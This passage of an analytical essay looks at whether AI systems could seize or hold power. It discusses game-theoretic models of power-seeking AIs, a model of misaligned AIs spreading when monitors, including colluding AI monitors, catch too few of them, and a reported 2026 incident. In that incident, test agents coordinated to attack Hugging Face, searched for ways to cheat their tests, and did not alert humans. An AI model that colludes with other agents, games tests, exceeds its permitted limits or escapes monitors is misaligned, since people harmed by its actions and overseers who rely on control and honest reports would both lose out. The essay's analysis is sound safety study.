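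The computer scientist Yann LeCun disagrees. Mohseni reports his view that AI systems will stay subservient however intelligent they become, because people set their goals. This assumes that a system ends up with the goals its developers tried to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more convincingly that organisations can control AI without having to outthink it, by using ordinary precautions such as audits, fail-safes and strict limits on what each system can access. These precautions seem well suited to a system that processes insurance claims, but a dictator who has given an AI control of his army has already removed the most important limits on its access.

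If LeCun is right, depending on AI is much less of a problem for the faction. Mohseni points out that everyone else would then have to bargain with the people who controlled the AI, and would need those people to care about them.

### A superintelligence with subordinates

A misaligned AI might itself struggle to get other AIs to obey. The economist Joshua Gans (2017) argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* that this could stop an AI whose only goal is making paperclips from seizing the world's resources.

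Gans imagines an economy in which the strong can take everything from anyone weaker. The AI starts with no strength and can acquire more at a cost. Let f(s) be what people of strength s own, and c(y) the cost of reaching strength y. After taking everything from the people below that level and paying the cost, the AI has

∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

It gains from becoming slightly stronger whenever f(y) is greater than c′(y), the extra cost of doing so. If this is true at every higher level of strength, it ends up with everything.

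Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs that specialise in particular tasks, including gaining power. To gain power, the paperclip AI would therefore have to switch on an AI whose goal was power. That AI would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI, and would use all the available resources, including the metal for the paperclips, to become stronger still. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches it on. It does switch on AIs that research better ways to make paperclips, because it can still withhold resources from them. Since it hasn't gained power, it has to buy whatever it wants from people, so they are no worse off.

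The paperclip AI could try to design a subordinate that handed over everything it took. Gans replies that such a subordinate could never be certain its work was finished. It could not correct a mistake after letting the paperclip AI switch it off, so it would have a reason to keep running and gathering power in case it was needed.

This argument holds only if the subordinate is certain to turn against the paperclip AI. Suppose the paperclip AI can make 100 tonnes of paperclips alone, 10,000 tonnes if the subordinate stays loyal, and none if it doesn't. Delegating then produces more paperclips on average if the chance of loyalty is above 1 percent. Human rulers have often delegated despite the risk of betrayal. In 49 BC, Julius Caesar used the army that Rome had given him in Gaul to start a civil war, which he won. Rome kept giving armies to generals because it could not hold its provinces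 without them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* avoids the problem by assuming an AI strong enough to control its subordinates.

An AI might not need to control subordinates if they were copies of itself. Gans's problem arises only when the two AIs have different interests. If every copy wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, it doesn't matter to any of them which copy makes the paperclips. Gans accepts that his argument fails if an AI can keep its original goals as it improves, and he leaves open whether it can. But two copies can have the same program and still be rivals. If each wants to keep itself running, they may fight over the last working computer.

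An AI that has to improve itself may also find it harder to keep the same goals than one that only has to copy itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, describes the problem of building a more intelligent successor that is still trustworthy. People face this problem with AI, and an AI would face it with its own successor. Even its future self would be part of its environment. The paper adds that a successor might be malicious, and that nobody knows how to define what it would mean for it not to be.

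An AI that could already defeat humanity by running hundreds of millions of copies, as in Karnofsky's scenario, could put off this problem until afterwards. An AI that first needed a much more capable successor would have to solve the problem or risk leaving it unsolved. It might be better than people at finding a solution, but it would also have a reason to go slowly.

### Copies that stop being identical

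Even exact copies may drift apart as they learn different jobs. Mohseni, whose bargaining model treats AI as a single party, also considers what happens when some AIs care about people and others don't. Aligned AIs leave people a share x of their resources. Misaligned AIs keep everything, and Mohseni assumes that AIs spread in proportion to what they keep. Suppose monitors catch a misaligned AI with probability q and then take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned AIs spread if

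σq < x

If aligned AIs leave people 10 percent, and monitors catch 40 percent of misaligned AIs and take half of what they have, misaligned AIs have an expected loss of 20 percent, more than aligned AIs give up, and die out. If monitors catch only 10 percent of them, the expected loss is 5 percent and misaligned AIs spread. Aligned AIs need more protection if they leave people more, and at 30 percent, even catching 40 percent of misaligned AIs would not be enough.

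The danger grows if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, since misaligned ones won't report each other. Let z be the misaligned fraction of the population and q₀ the chance of detection when all the monitors are aligned. The chance of detection is then q₀(1 − z), and misaligned AIs take over once z is above

1 − x/(σq₀)

In the example with the better monitors, this tipping point is 50 percent. If 60 percent of the AIs are misaligned, monitors catch only 16 percent of them, and the expected loss falls to 8 percent. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population they watch.

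Today companies decide how many copies of an AI to run, and an AI that kept resources for itself would probably lose customers. Mohseni counts losing customers and being retired by developers as sanctions. The assumption that greedier AIs spread faster is more plausible for AIs that run their own data centres.

The same reasoning could apply to a misaligned superintelligence's own copies, because making paperclips also uses resources that a copy could use to grow. Suppose an AI's resources double every year if it reinvests them all. A copy that uses a tenth of them each year to make paperclips grows by 80 percent a year, so a variant that cares only about growth will gradually overtake it. If that variant starts with a thousandth of the resources, it will have half of them after about 66 years. That leaves plenty of time to find it, but the AI would have to keep looking. It could forbid its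 copies to change and check their files regularly, but then they couldn't learn anything that required changing those files.

### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks, many of which were impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately, but some found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and together they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent of those involved were copies of one internal OpenAI model.

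No person had told the agents to cooperate, although some agents began directing others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work directly or indirectly from a single coordinator. Agents also developed rules for pausing or vetoing work. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and the investigators didn't notice any agents benefiting from others' work without contributing.

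Cooperation sometimes broke down. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object. Another accidentally posted under a different agent's name and set off a response it hadn't intended. The agents looked for a general method of cheating on their tests but never found one.

This is good evidence that copies of an AI can organise themselves without a commander, but weaker evidence about a struggle for power. The agents had an obvious common interest, since a way to cheat would have helped them all, and OpenAI may have trained them to work with other agents. The episode lasted only days. The 700 were also not a random sample of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started, most of which never used the board. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI to read most of the records, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

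The incident is also a problem for LeCun's view. The agents' instructions limited how they could solve their tasks, and many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside those limits. A few held back for ethical reasons, but most carried on. The investigators found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none did. People could still stop the agents, since Hugging Face shut them out and OpenAI later deactivated the internal model. A faction that relied on such agents to run its army and power stations would find it much harder to stop them.

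### Would one AI think another had a right to rule?

Most of the agents seem to have joined the attack because they thought it would help with their tests. In an analysis of 100 that joined during the busiest period, 97 wanted information about how the tests were scored. Only 25 mentioned an assignment, and 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. Shared goals therefore explain most of their cooperation, and the agents had few ways to punish one another.

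But some of the agents treated the group as an authority. One asked for consent before emailing someone outside, another vetoed the email as manipulative, and the first dropped the idea. Another agent reasoned that it "should obey collective" when others asked it to risk its own task, though it later tried to delay. A few reported their worries to the message board instead of to a person. This behavior may have come from something like a belief in the group's right to decide, a habit from training, or an imitation of how people write about teams.

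An AI's obedience would look more like legitimacy if it followed orders that didn't serve its goals, when nobody could punish it for refusing. Developers already try to train something similar. OpenAI, for example, wants its models to put OpenAI's rules above instructions from companies that use the models, and those companies' instructions above ordinary users'. Such a model is supposed to obey because of who gives the order, much as Weber's officials obey whoever lawfully holds an office. People disagree about whether an AI can believe anything, but a ruler would mainly care whether it obeyed.

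If this training worked, a faction would need its machines to recognise its leader as the person entitled to command them. That could be much easier than convincing human soldiers. Japanese officers had learned from childhood to revere the emperor, whereas an engineer might need only one software update to change whom a robot army recognises. The leader would then depend heavily on whoever could make that update, whether that was an engineer or an AI.

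A superintelligence would have little use for legitimacy among copies that shared its goals. It could use rewards and punishments to get AIs with different goals to cooperate, but it would have to keep watching them. AIs that accepted its authority would need less watching, just as willing taxpayers need fewer inspectors in Levi's account. To build such AIs, it would first have to work out how to make that acceptance last as they learned and became more capable.
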